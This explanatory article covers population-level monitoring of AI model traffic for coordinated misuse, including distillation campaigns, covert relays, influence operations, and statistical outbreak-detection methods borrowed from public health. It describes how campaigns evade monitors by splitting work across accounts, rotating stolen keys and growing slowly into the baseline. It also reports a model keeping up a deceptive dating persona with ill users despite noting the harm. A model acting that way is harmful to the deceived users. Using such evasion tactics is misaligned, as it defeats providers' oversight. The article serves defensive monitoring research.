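# Population-level surveillance of AI model usage for emerging misuse

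## What is population-level surveillance of model usage, and what could it add to checking single requests?

Population-level surveillance of AI model usage means looking for patterns across many accounts rather than judging a single request or account. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large language models on their own computers and sell access to them, so customers' requests pass through their systems. The companies check these requests for misuse, mostly one conversation at a time. This works when the misuse is visible in the conversation. It works badly against a campaign (the coordinated use of a model for one purpose, usually through several accounts), because the people running it can split the work into pieces that each look ordinary.

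Public health departments face a similar problem. One patient with diarrhoea is weak evidence of an outbreak, but a few hundred in one part of a city within a week may be the start of one. Departments built systems that count the symptoms patients report in emergency rooms, so that they could notice such clusters before laboratories had identified anything. By 2003 more than 100 US health jurisdictions used these methods, according to *Beyond traditional surveillance* (May, Chretien and Pavlin, 2009). Similar counts of model requests might reveal a new misuse campaign before any single request looks suspicious.

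### What a provider can see

A person who uses a model through a website or an app has an account, and the exchanges under that account form conversations. Software developers use an application programming interface (API), a channel through which their own programs send requests to the model and receive responses. Either way, the provider handles the text of the request and response, plus metadata such as the time, network address and input size. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) list these sources in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable ‘Artificial Intelligence as a Service’*, along with data that a provider can derive from them, such as a profile of typical use. They note that providers already have to record some of this data because they bill by use.

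A provider can learn little from an account about who is using its model. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish the company that develops a model, the company that hosts it and the company that builds an application on it. OpenAI is all three for ChatGPT, but learners using Duolingo Max, a language-learning app built on OpenAI's GPT-4, reach the model through another company. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says that companies building on its models should attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a hashed string that stands for one end user, but OpenAI does not require it. Without these identifiers, thousands of end users can reach the model as one API customer. When somebody runs a downloadable model on private hardware, no provider sees the traffic.

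### One request, one account, the whole population

A single-request monitor checks one request or conversation without using information from other accounts. It is usually a classifier trained to sort text into harmful and harmless, or a second language model instructed to do the same. These monitors can work well. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations and set it to flag at most 5% of benign sessions. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a language model that read the text. The benign sessions were deliberately hard, so the share flagged in everyday traffic should be lower. But even 1% of a large service's conversations is far more than a team of reviewers can read, so a provider has reason to set the alarm threshold high and let everything below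 it through.

Account-level monitoring adds up what one customer does over time. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer whose suspicious activity passes certain thresholds can temporarily lose access to the models with the strongest hacking skills, and if the customer has not supplied safety identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a 2025 Anthropic post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a request to click a button on a website. The request may come from a developer testing an interface or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a reviewer cannot tell which from one click. In their system, a language model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, typically for a single user, so that a reviewer can review hundreds of interactions in one report.

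Neither level helps much if the clicks come from hundreds of accounts with a few clicks each. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated this kind of spread for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. Khilar placed fifty colluding accounts in real chat traffic and gave each one the query volume of a typical user. Tests that judged accounts one by one caught essentially none of these campaigns. This is partly because the simulation matched each account's volume to a typical user's, which left per-account tests little to detect, but a competent attacker would do the same.

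Population-level surveillance examines a group of accounts or the traffic as a whole. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) frames the question as whether repeated queries measurably shift traffic away from trusted benign traffic, even if no single query is anomalous. Providers already do some of this. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes real-time classifiers, action against accounts, and broader monitoring, including a tool that groups conversations into general topic clusters.

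For AI services, the idea goes back to a 2020 proposal by Javadi and colleagues, who had in mind face recognition and translation more than chatbots. For risks a provider can foresee, they suggested specific indicators. For example, a customer who searches for the same face across a large number of images may be tracking someone. For unforeseen risks, they proposed comparing usage profiles across customers. If most customers behave properly, an unusual profile is worth investigating. They also noted that some attacks on a model might need coordination across multiple accounts. *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, a follow-up by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, distinguishes "trait-based" from "discovery-based" analysis, and analysis of one tenant (a customer of the service) from analysis across tenants. Looking for new campaigns in aggregate traffic is discovery-based analysis across tenants.

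The 2020 paper tested nothing and acknowledged that patterns of use would often only hint at misuse. It also gave reasons a provider might prefer not to monitor usage. Under European data protection law, monitoring sensitive personal data would probably need the explicit consent of the people concerned, whom the provider cannot identify without first processing the data. A company that actively monitored its customers might also lose legal protections that depend on its not knowing of illegal activity, so it could be tempted to "play dumb".

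### Forty ordinary accounts

In an invented example, forty accounts on a chat service each send about a dozen requests during one week in March. The requests are for a polite message from a landlord to a prospective tenant, in good French, Dutch or Polish, explaining that the flat is still available, that the owner is working abroad, and that a deposit will hold it. The flats don't exist, and all forty accounts belong to one group of fraudsters.

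A monitor that checks one request at a time has no grounds to flag these letters, because honest landlords write similar ones. Checking each account separately doesn't help either, because a dozen letters a week is normal for a small letting agency. Comparing accounts can reveal a pattern. Suppose about sixty accounts request such letters in a usual March week, but this week a hundred do, and in the letters from forty of them the owner is always abroad.

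In September, when students are looking for rooms and people are subletting, a hundred accounts may ask for such letters without any fraud. This is benign coordination, in which ordinary users behave alike for innocent reasons. Khilar's examples are a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts that send templated prompts from several accounts. A monitor that searches for unusually coordinated groups will always find some group, so a campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive innocent group of the same week.

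### Three meanings of "before single requests look suspicious"

None of the forty accounts breaks a rule in any single request. This is one kind of emerging misuse, and the hardest for single-request monitors to catch. A better classifier would not help, because it could not block the fraudsters' letters without also blocking the landlords' letters. Documented hacking campaigns have worked the same way, with operators asking a model to map a system in one session and validate credentials in another. The harm comes from the requests in combination, so finding it requires looking at them together.

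Suppose instead that some of the fraudsters ask for the message to discourage a visit to the flat. A monitor that scores requests from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm at 0.8 gives these requests a 0.4. If 5% of ordinary conversations about rentals score that high, forty unrelated accounts with one conversation each would produce about two such scores, and twenty would be almost impossible by chance. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built on this principle. It groups similar requests from different accounts and adds up the highest suspicion scores in each group. If the sum passes a threshold, a language model reads the related requests together. The calculation for the forty accounts makes the method look more effective than it is, because it assumes that somebody has already picked those accounts out of millions.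 It also treats the accounts as independent, although users writing about the same subject in the same week are not.

The phrase can also mean that the harm is new and no classifier for it exists. Rental fraud, for example, may be missing from the provider's list of harms. A human reader might find the requests suspicious at once, but no human is reading them. Sumers and colleagues describe this as a weakness of classifiers, which developers typically train on a specific set of harms. They add that having people review the unflagged remainder is impractical and raises privacy concerns. A population-level alarm is needed only until analysts know about the fraud and can write a rule or train a classifier, which lets the single-request monitor check for it.

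New harms are also where the case for surveillance across accounts is least secure. The summarising system that Sumers and colleagues describe flagged attempts to buy precursors for explosives, although its written specification did not explicitly cover them. The language model had instructions to report overtly harmful use of any kind. A monitor with instructions that broad can catch some new harms without comparing accounts, but it cannot catch a new harm if every piece of it looks harmless.

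### Syndromic surveillance

Syndromic surveillance is the public-health practice that matches this problem. It monitors health data that exist before diagnosis for signs of an outbreak. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, a 2004 report by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues from a working group of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defines the practice by the data it uses. A laboratory-confirmed case of a notifiable disease belongs to traditional surveillance, whereas the number of tests doctors order is a syndromic indicator because it can rise before any result comes back. Other indicators are the complaints patients bring to emergency rooms, ambulance logs, medicine sales, and absences from school or work.

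Syndromic surveillance is meant to gain time. *Utility of a near real-time emergency department syndromic surveillance system* notes that laboratory confirmation can take several days, and the early designers had bioterrorism in mind, where days would matter. The US system has since grown, and in 2026 the CDC receives data from at least 86% of the country's emergency departments. According to CDC's *About NSSP*, the data are ready for analysis within 24 hours of a visit. The record of these systems is mixed. *Biosurveillance* credits alert clinicians working with laboratory technicians, rather than surveillance systems, with diagnosing the first West Nile cases of 1999 and the anthrax of 2001. May and colleagues describe the method as a supplement to traditional surveillance.

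Buehler and colleagues draw a distinction that also applies well to model usage. Health workers investigate every case of sudden limp paralysis because it is rare, serious and fairly specific to polio. The early symptoms of diseases that a terrorist might spread are common and nonspecific, so syndromic surveillance is meant to detect an excess of cases, not single ones. Similarly, a request for help making nerve gas warrants investigation on its own, but a request for a landlord's letter is as ordinary as a cough, and only an excess of such requests might indicate misuse.

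| Public health | Model usage |
|---|---|
| Patient visit | Conversation |
| Symptom group, such as respiratory complaints | Usage category, such as letters about rentals |
| Neighbourhood | Group of accounts |
| Health department | Provider's safety team |

The third row requires choosing how to group accounts. *Early Detection of Disease Outbreaks* (2005) reports that researchers searching New York's emergency-room records for clusters of diarrhoea grouped patients once by home address and once by hospital, since an outbreak that starts in a school or workplace may not show up on a map of homes. A safety team could group accounts by similarity of text, payment card, network address or registration date, and each grouping would suit a different sort of campaign.

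A model provider gets more detailed data than a health department, and gets it sooner. An emergency-room complaint reaches the health department's analysts as a short phrase, typed by a clerk or triage nurse and passed through several systems. The provider processes the full text of a conversation as it happens, though its privacy commitments may limit what its analysts can do with that text.

### Where the comparison fails

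The number of accounts can overstate or understate the number of people using a model. A hospital can usually avoid counting the same emergency-room patient many times, but one person can open many accounts. Khilar had to treat each network address as an account, which merges everyone behind a shared connection. An account can also change hands without notice. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took an API key from a company and used it to attack other organisations for roughly three weeks.

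Safety teams also have no equivalent of a laboratory test for intent. Syndromic data are vague, but a health department can test samples to learn what the patients had. May and colleagues cite a count of 7,195 patients with fever, of whom only 8% had dengue, which is a discouraging figure but one that could be established. A safety team that investigates forty accounts can only judge what the users intended. OpenAI warns that its cybersecurity safeguards may flag legitimate security research, and Alfano and colleagues call the boundary between defensive and offensive use "often highly nuanced". Khilar's monitor had the same difficulty with groups of accounts, because a customer benchmarking a model from ten accounts looks like someone distilling it. This uncertainty weakens evaluation as well as enforcement, because nobody can say with confidence how many campaigns a detector missed.

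Finally, people misusing a model may adapt to surveillance, whereas norovirus does not react to a health department's alarm threshold. Anthropic reports that sophisticated actors continuously test its safeguards and try to get around them. Fraudsters who learn that a provider watches for sudden increases can add accounts slowly, until their traffic becomes part of the provider's baseline. A method's record against natural outbreaks is therefore an optimistic guide to how well it would detect a campaign whose operators know about it.

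### How to judge a detector

Five terms recur in both fields. The baseline is the count or pattern expected from past data if nothing unusual is happening. The false-alarm rate is how often a detector fires when there is nothing to find, and it is meaningful only with a unit, such as per category per day. The detection rate, which epidemiologists call sensitivity, is the share of real or simulated events that a detector catches. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real events. Timeliness is how early an alarm comes, measured from the start of the event or against when people would otherwise have found it.

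Even when the false-alarm rate is low, the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are real) can be very low. A provider that watches 1,000 usage categories with a false-alarm rate of 1% per category per day would get about seventy false alarms a week. If one real campaign starts each week and the detection rate is 70%, roughly one alarm in a hundred is real. A stricter threshold might cut false alarms to seven a week and the detection rate to 50%. About one alarm in fifteen would then be real, but the provider would miss half the campaigns.

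Buehler and colleagues accept that the positive predictive value for terrorism will stay near zero because terrorism is extremely rare, and that such a system must be justified partly by the ordinary outbreaks it finds. They add that a statistical deviation is a reason to investigate and does not by itself define an outbreak. If a health department moves the threshold to reduce missed events, it gets more false alarms, and vice versa. To improve one without worsening the other, it has to add a new type of data or use a better detection algorithm. A model provider could, for example, analyze registration and payment records alongside the text of requests.

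## Which real misuse campaigns could be seen only across accounts?

The forty rental fraudsters are fictional, but cases published by AI companies since 2025 show that campaigns like theirs exist. In the two clearest cases, a network of dating apps and a secret relay of customers' requests, a careful reviewer could have read the conversations one by one without finding the misuse. In many of the other cases, though, a single account, and sometimes a single conversation, contained enough evidence to expose the operators.

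### Dating apps

In September 2026, Anthropic described a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but Anthropic's model Claude ran about three in four of the profiles. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking with at least 25,000 people. These conversations contained about 2.36 million messages, or at most seven per person per day, which is unremarkable for online dating.

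A single exchange consisted of a flirtatious message and a reply in character. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says that no exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. There were hints in a small number of sampled conversations, some with users who had disclosed a serious illness, where the model mentioned the harm in its reasoning but continued in persona.

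Comparing accounts offered more evidence, since thousands of personas moved through the same sequence of conversational stages and deflected requests for video calls. But a legitimate companion app with thousands of characters could produce much of this pattern. Unlike such an app, the studio told its users they were talking to people, but it did so outside the model's traffic. Aggregate data could therefore have justified an investigation without settling what the studio was doing. Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, which resell access to models, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts.

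A monitor that read single conversations could have caught a similar crime. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that involved a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. One user who wanted tax advice gave "scammer" as their occupation. The scammers also asked for daily reports giving each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment.

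### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic calls it illicit when another company does it covertly, at industrial scale and without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its response) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic's sample prompt instructs the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning. A real analyst might write the same prompt, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

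DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of these, but it left some of the plainest traces. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Population-level surveillance is meant to detect this sort of sudden switch by many accounts at once, although honest customers also rush to try new models.

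The largest campaign came later, between May and July 2026, when Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges that it attributes to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each request contained a task, often in software engineering, and a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Many people ask a model to show its reasoning, so one such request is only mildly odd, but identical wording from thousands of supposedly unrelated accounts is much stranger. Even then, a provider would have to rule out a popular software tool that inserts the same text for every user.

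When Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Xiaomi. When customers share accounts like this, grouping accounts by network address or payment method may lead to a reseller with many customers, while grouping them by text is more likely to isolate one customer's campaign.

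### The Moonshot relay

According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed requests from customers who thought they were using its Kimi model to Claude, and gave them Claude's answers without telling them. Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. Over ten days it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

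Each exchange in the relay contained whatever a Kimi customer had asked. Some requests were alarming on their own. For example, one user, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. A monitor might have flagged that request, but it would have revealed information only about the user, not the relay.

The relay is also hard to detect by comparing texts. Its requests came from unrelated people with unrelated purposes, so they had no common wording, and their mix of topics probably resembled ordinary demand. The accounts did share an origin in a network of false identities. Anthropic says that it searches metadata for irregular activity to find such networks, then tries to attribute each whole network to one organisation. It doesn't say whether it found Moonshot's network this way. Moonshot later extracted Claude's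 reasoning from saved exchanges, and those requests would have been easier to recognise.

### Requests per account

Dividing the published totals by the number of accounts gives a rough idea of what a check on each account's volume could have detected. The table also includes Xiaomi and Zhipu, two other Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Days | Accounts | Per account per day |
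|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | 1 | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 10 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot relay | Almost 300,000 | 10 | 5,380 | About 5.6 |

These averages assume that all of each campaign's exchanges went through the accounts listed. The Zhipu figure is the least certain, because the company rotated its accounts and Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to it in the same period.

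At its peak, an average Alibaba account sent a request every 100 seconds, day and night. A volume check could flag that rate, especially on an account presented as a private individual's. The same rate would be weaker evidence of misuse on the API, where one developer's coding agent can send hundreds of requests in a working day. The relay's accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day, and any limit low enough to catch them would also catch many ordinary users.

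The relay figure covers only one ten-day period. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. If all those exchanges had gone through the same 5,380 accounts, each account would have sent about 46 a day, still a modest number.

Volume checks on single accounts are still useful because they can force a large campaign to spread out. To send 3 million requests a day at the relay's rate per account, Alibaba would have needed about 540,000 accounts, and opening and paying for that many would have created patterns of its own.

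### Hacking campaigns

The best-known case of 2025 is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November. MSSP Alert's trade-press article *Google* reports that a Chinese-backed group used Claude to try to break into about 30 global companies and succeeded in a few. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six critical decision points in each attempt.

In a campaign like this, a single exchange might be one network scan or one password test, as in authorised security testing. But the steps against one target follow each other, so a provider that adds up an account's activity over several hours may not need to look at other accounts. The published figures cover targets and automation, but not whether the operators divided their work among accounts in a way that would have defeated such a check.

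Comparing accounts is more valuable when attackers use stolen API keys. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. Anthropic reports that the hacktivist rotated the keys so that the requests mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners. Each owner's account therefore contained only a fragment of the campaign.

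Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. It covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's Gemini, so Google could not have found all of it in its own model traffic. According to CyberInsider's report on an earlier Google tracker from 2026, one financially motivated actor built and launched a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. A detector that compares daily counts could easily raise its alarm only after such an operation had started. Google based the earlier tracker partly on investigations of break-ins at victim organisations, and such break-ins can be noticed without analysing model traffic.

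### Influence operations

Propaganda produces some of the most ordinary requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to translate and edit material and to write reports for their superiors, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). They also used it to create fake leaked documents. A monitor has little reason to stop a translation, but a forged leak or a report to a superior might be more revealing.

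OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale. They were the first it considered high-impact (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*). Yet the Russian centre's employees appear to have written much of its published material themselves, so the number of model requests would have been a poor measure of the campaign's importance.

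OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes probably Chinese accounts that wrote comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI reports in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) that it found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. Many Americans hold the same view about data centres, and some presumably use ChatGPT to express it, so a provider that investigates every group of accounts with the same political complaint will end up investigating genuine protesters.

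In other cases the requests contained more clues. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts that wrote posts promoting a supposed institute in Israel. The posts looked like routine publicity, but the operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that the author was Russian. OpenAI's investigation started with AI-generated social media posts and led to the institute's website, where 34 of 36 sampled articles were copies of other people's work.

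The number of accounts is also a poor measure of an influence operation's size. Anthropic found a French advertising agency that used one Claude account to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. The coordination was visible on the web, where the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Members of an Iranian opposition network used separate accounts with no shared infrastructure or visible signs of coordination, but they applied the same playbook in every workspace. Comparing texts across accounts could have linked them even though metadata could not.

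### Which sense of "before" fits each case

The table sorts the cases by the three meanings of "before single requests look suspicious". This sorting is a judgement, because no provider has published the scores its monitors gave these requests.

| Campaign | Why one request did not stand out | Was a comparison across accounts needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Dating apps | It broke no visible rule | Yes, plus evidence from outside |
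| February distillation campaigns | It broke no visible rule | Yes |
| Moonshot relay | It broke no visible rule | Yes, mainly of metadata |
| Data-centre comments | It broke no visible rule | Probably |
| Alibaba | It was weakly suspicious | Helpful, though account volume was also high |
| Espionage and credential theft | It was probably weakly suspicious | Unclear; one account's history might do |
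| Fake institute in Israel | It was weakly suspicious | Helpful |
| False-front operations | It varied from harmless to suspicious | Unclear |
| Weapons software | No dedicated classifier existed | Not shown |
| Cambodian romance scam | It often did stand out | No |

The weapons cases come closest to a new harm for which the provider had no classifier. Anthropic describes developing conventional weapons software as a new category in its threat reports, and it recently launched classifiers for weapons development. One group in Yemen worked on guidance software for rockets and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed its full purpose. But Anthropic's existing safeguards blocked many of the group's requests. This is weak evidence that detecting new harms requires surveillance across accounts, and the published cases contain no stronger evidence.

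### How providers found the campaigns

Anthropic's September report describes nine influence operations and gives a source for each discovery. Two of the discoveries began with outside tips, one from researchers who track Russian influence and one from OpenAI. Anthropic credits "internal detections" for two others and its own investigations for the remaining five. These descriptions don't show whether the first signal was a flagged request, an unusual account or a pattern across accounts.

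In one biological case, a single-request monitor raised the alarm before investigators searched across accounts. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous, and investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude. This sequence is probably common, since an investigator who already has one bad account can look for others with the same payment details or wording. That is much easier than finding a group when no member has attracted attention.

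Anthropic has also run searches that didn't start from a flagged request. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It has also used Clio, its topic-clustering tool, to find networks of coordinated accounts.

### What threat reports leave out

Providers can publish only the campaigns they caught, and they choose among those. Anthropic says that its cases are not typical misuse and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. The reports therefore prove that certain kinds of campaign exist, but nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. Researchers can calculate that rate for simulated campaigns they plant in traffic, but they have to guess how real operators behave.

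The selection favours long campaigns. Suppose a provider has a 1% chance of discovering any campaign on each day it runs. It would find about 7% of campaigns that last a week and 60% of those that last 90 days. A 90-day campaign would therefore be almost nine times as likely to appear in its reports as a week-long one, even if short campaigns were far more common. The missing short campaigns matter a great deal for a method meant to give early warning.

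Careless operators are probably overrepresented too. The Iranian state-aligned users in Anthropic's report hid their location with VPNs, then repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. A group that kept such details out of its prompts would be harder to find and write about.

A single provider also does not see a whole campaign. The dating-app studio used models from several companies for different jobs, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. Estimates of harm can be just as incomplete. OpenAI estimated that the Cambodian scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, based mainly on what the scammers typed, which OpenAI could not verify.

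Outsiders also cannot check most attributions. Anthropic linked the February campaigns to particular labs through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies, but it has not released the underlying records. It competes with the labs it accuses, and it used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. The attributions may still be correct, but the case for comparing accounts depends more on the number of accounts involved, since thousands of accounts sending the same instruction would be worth investigating whoever was behind them. Those account numbers also come only from the provider.

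## How do aberration detection systems decide that a count is too high?

Aberration detection systems compare the latest count, such as a day's conversations in one usage category, with a baseline, which is the count expected on a normal day. They raise an alarm when the excess passes a set limit. Estimating the baseline is harder than making the comparison, because ordinary use varies with the weekday, the season and the growth of the service.

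### C1, C2 and C3

The CDC built its Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) for places with little past data. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008) describe it in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* as a "drop-in" system for short events such as the Olympic Games. Interest grew after the anthrax letters of 2001, when health departments wanted tools that did not need years of records. Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005) report in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* that the EARS rules can start with as little as a week of data.

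The simplest rule, C1, takes the previous seven days and computes their mean m and their standard deviation s, which measures how widely the counts scatter. Then:

C1 = (today's count − m) / s

C1 raises an alarm when this value exceeds 3. Suppose a usage category had 12, 9, 11, 14, 10, 8 and 13 conversations on the past seven days. The mean is 11. The squared distances from the mean add up to 28, and dividing by six and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 2.16. The limit is therefore 11 + 3 × 2.16 = 17.5, so a day with 18 conversations raises an alarm and a day with 17 does not. (Some papers, such as *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, give the C1 limit as 2 because they subtract one standard deviation first. The rule is the same.)

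C2 uses the same formula, but its seven baseline days end three days before today. The gap matters because outbreaks usually last longer than a day. In the example, once the day with 18 conversations enters C1's baseline, the limit rises to 22.2, so a second day with 18 raises no alarm. C2 leaves the first day out of its baseline for two more days.

C3 combines the C2 values of three days:

C3 = max(0, C2 today − 1) + max(0, C2 yesterday − 1) + max(0, C2 the day before − 1)

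C3 raises an alarm when it exceeds 2. If C2 is 1.8 on three consecutive days, C3 is 2.4, which is enough for an alarm even though C2 stayed well below its limit of 3.

### Adding up small excesses

C3 imitates an older method from industrial quality control, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of excesses for as long as they last. Let x be today's count minus the expected count, divided by the standard deviation. The total S then changes each day as follows:

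S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − k)

An alarm follows when S passes a limit h. The allowance k, often 0.5, pulls the total back towards zero on ordinary days.

Suppose the expected count in the example stays at 11 and a campaign adds three conversations a day. Each day with 14 conversations gives an x of 1.39 and adds 0.89 to the CUSUM total, so with h set at 4 the CUSUM raises an alarm on the fifth day. C1 would probably never raise one, because 14 is well below its threshold of 17.5. If the count jumps to 18 instead, C1 raises an alarm the same day and the CUSUM a day later. C1 and C2 are therefore suited to sudden jumps, and the CUSUM to small excesses that persist.

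The CUSUM requires an expected count for each day. Fricker and colleagues predicted it by fitting a straight line with weekday adjustments to the previous eight weeks of counts, then applied the CUSUM to the prediction errors. *An automated, broad-based, near real-time public health surveillance system* (Muscatello, Churches and colleagues, 2005) describes surveillance of emergency departments in Sydney, where the expected count was the count from the same weekday a week earlier.

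### Seasons

An eight-week baseline contains no information about last summer. European agencies, which monitor many seasonal infections, tend to prefer a regression method to EARS, according to *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017). Farrington, Andrews and colleagues (1996), in *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease*, developed it for weekly infection reports in Britain. It takes a seven-week window around the current week from each of the past five years and fits:

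log μ = θ + βt

Here μ is the expected count in week t, θ sets the general level and β allows for a trend. The model assumes a variance of φμ. For independent events φ would be 1, but real counts usually vary more (overdispersion), which makes φ greater than 1.

From this model the method calculates an upper limit U that the count would rarely pass without an outbreak, typically with a probability of 0.005. It then scores the current week:

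X = (count − μ) / (U − μ)

A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. If the model expects 11 cases and U is 18, a count of 25 scores 2. Analysts can rank alarms by this score, which matters when they watch thousands of series.

English authorities used the original method for more than twenty years. Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, explain why it gave too many false alarms. To stop past outbreaks from inflating the baseline, it gave unusually high weeks less weight, but it did so too readily, and it relied on too few weeks. Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012), in *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, presented a revision, now known as Farrington Flexible. It uses every week of the five years and models the season with a ten-level term:

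log μ = θ + βt + δ(season)

It also reduces the weight of a past week only when that week's count is far from the expected value, and it takes U from a negative binomial distribution, which allows for overdispersion.

Model usage presumably varies with the calendar too, for example around exam weeks and tax deadlines. But ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so in 2026 it does not have the five years of history this method normally uses, and people used it very differently in its first year.

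### The cost of watching thousands of categories

If a category's daily count followed a normal curve with a known mean and standard deviation, it would exceed the three-standard-deviation limit on 0.135% of days. A provider watching 5,000 such categories would get about 7 false alarms a day.

C1 estimates both the mean and the standard deviation from seven days of counts. Today's count differs from the estimated mean partly because the estimate is slightly wrong, which reduces the effective limit from 3 to 3 / √(1 + 1/7), or 2.81. The estimated standard deviation is also too small in some weeks, when the seven counts fall close together. Student's t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom accounts for this, and about 1.55% of that distribution lies above 2.81. The provider should expect about 77 false alarms a day, eleven times as many as under the normal curve. With a stable eight-week baseline,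 the same calculation gives about 11 false alarms a day.

The estimate of 77 false alarms a day may be too low. On simulated data with no outbreaks, Hutwagner and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 2.8% per day for C1 and C2, which would be 140 false alarms a day across 5,000 categories. Their data included weekday, holiday and seasonal changes, which the t distribution does not account for. Ye, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *SCM* that a similar rule, with a limit of two standard deviations, gave 191 signals in 184 days at Shanghai's 2010 World Exposition, none of which was an outbreak.

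To get back to 7 false alarms a day with a seven-day baseline, the provider would need to raise the limit to about 5.2 standard deviations, or 23 conversations in the example. The Bonferroni correction is stricter. It divides the tolerated error probability by the number of categories, so that even one false alarm is unlikely. *An Algorithm for Early Outbreak Detection in Multiple Data Streams* warns that such corrections can be extremely conservative.

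False-discovery control allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of all alarms. In the standard version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, an analyst converts each count to a p-value, the probability of a count at least that high if nothing has changed, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m categories and a tolerated false share of q, the analyst finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than k × q / m, and investigates the k categories with the smallest p-values. With 5,000 categories and a tolerated share of 10%, a lone alarm needs a p-value of 0.00002 or less. If fifty categories look unusual on the same day, the fiftieth-smallest p-value only has to be 0.001 or less. *An Improved EWMA-Based Method for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Regions* combines false-discovery control with a CUSUM for each region, and reports that the combination detected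 a 2011 *Salmonella* outbreak.

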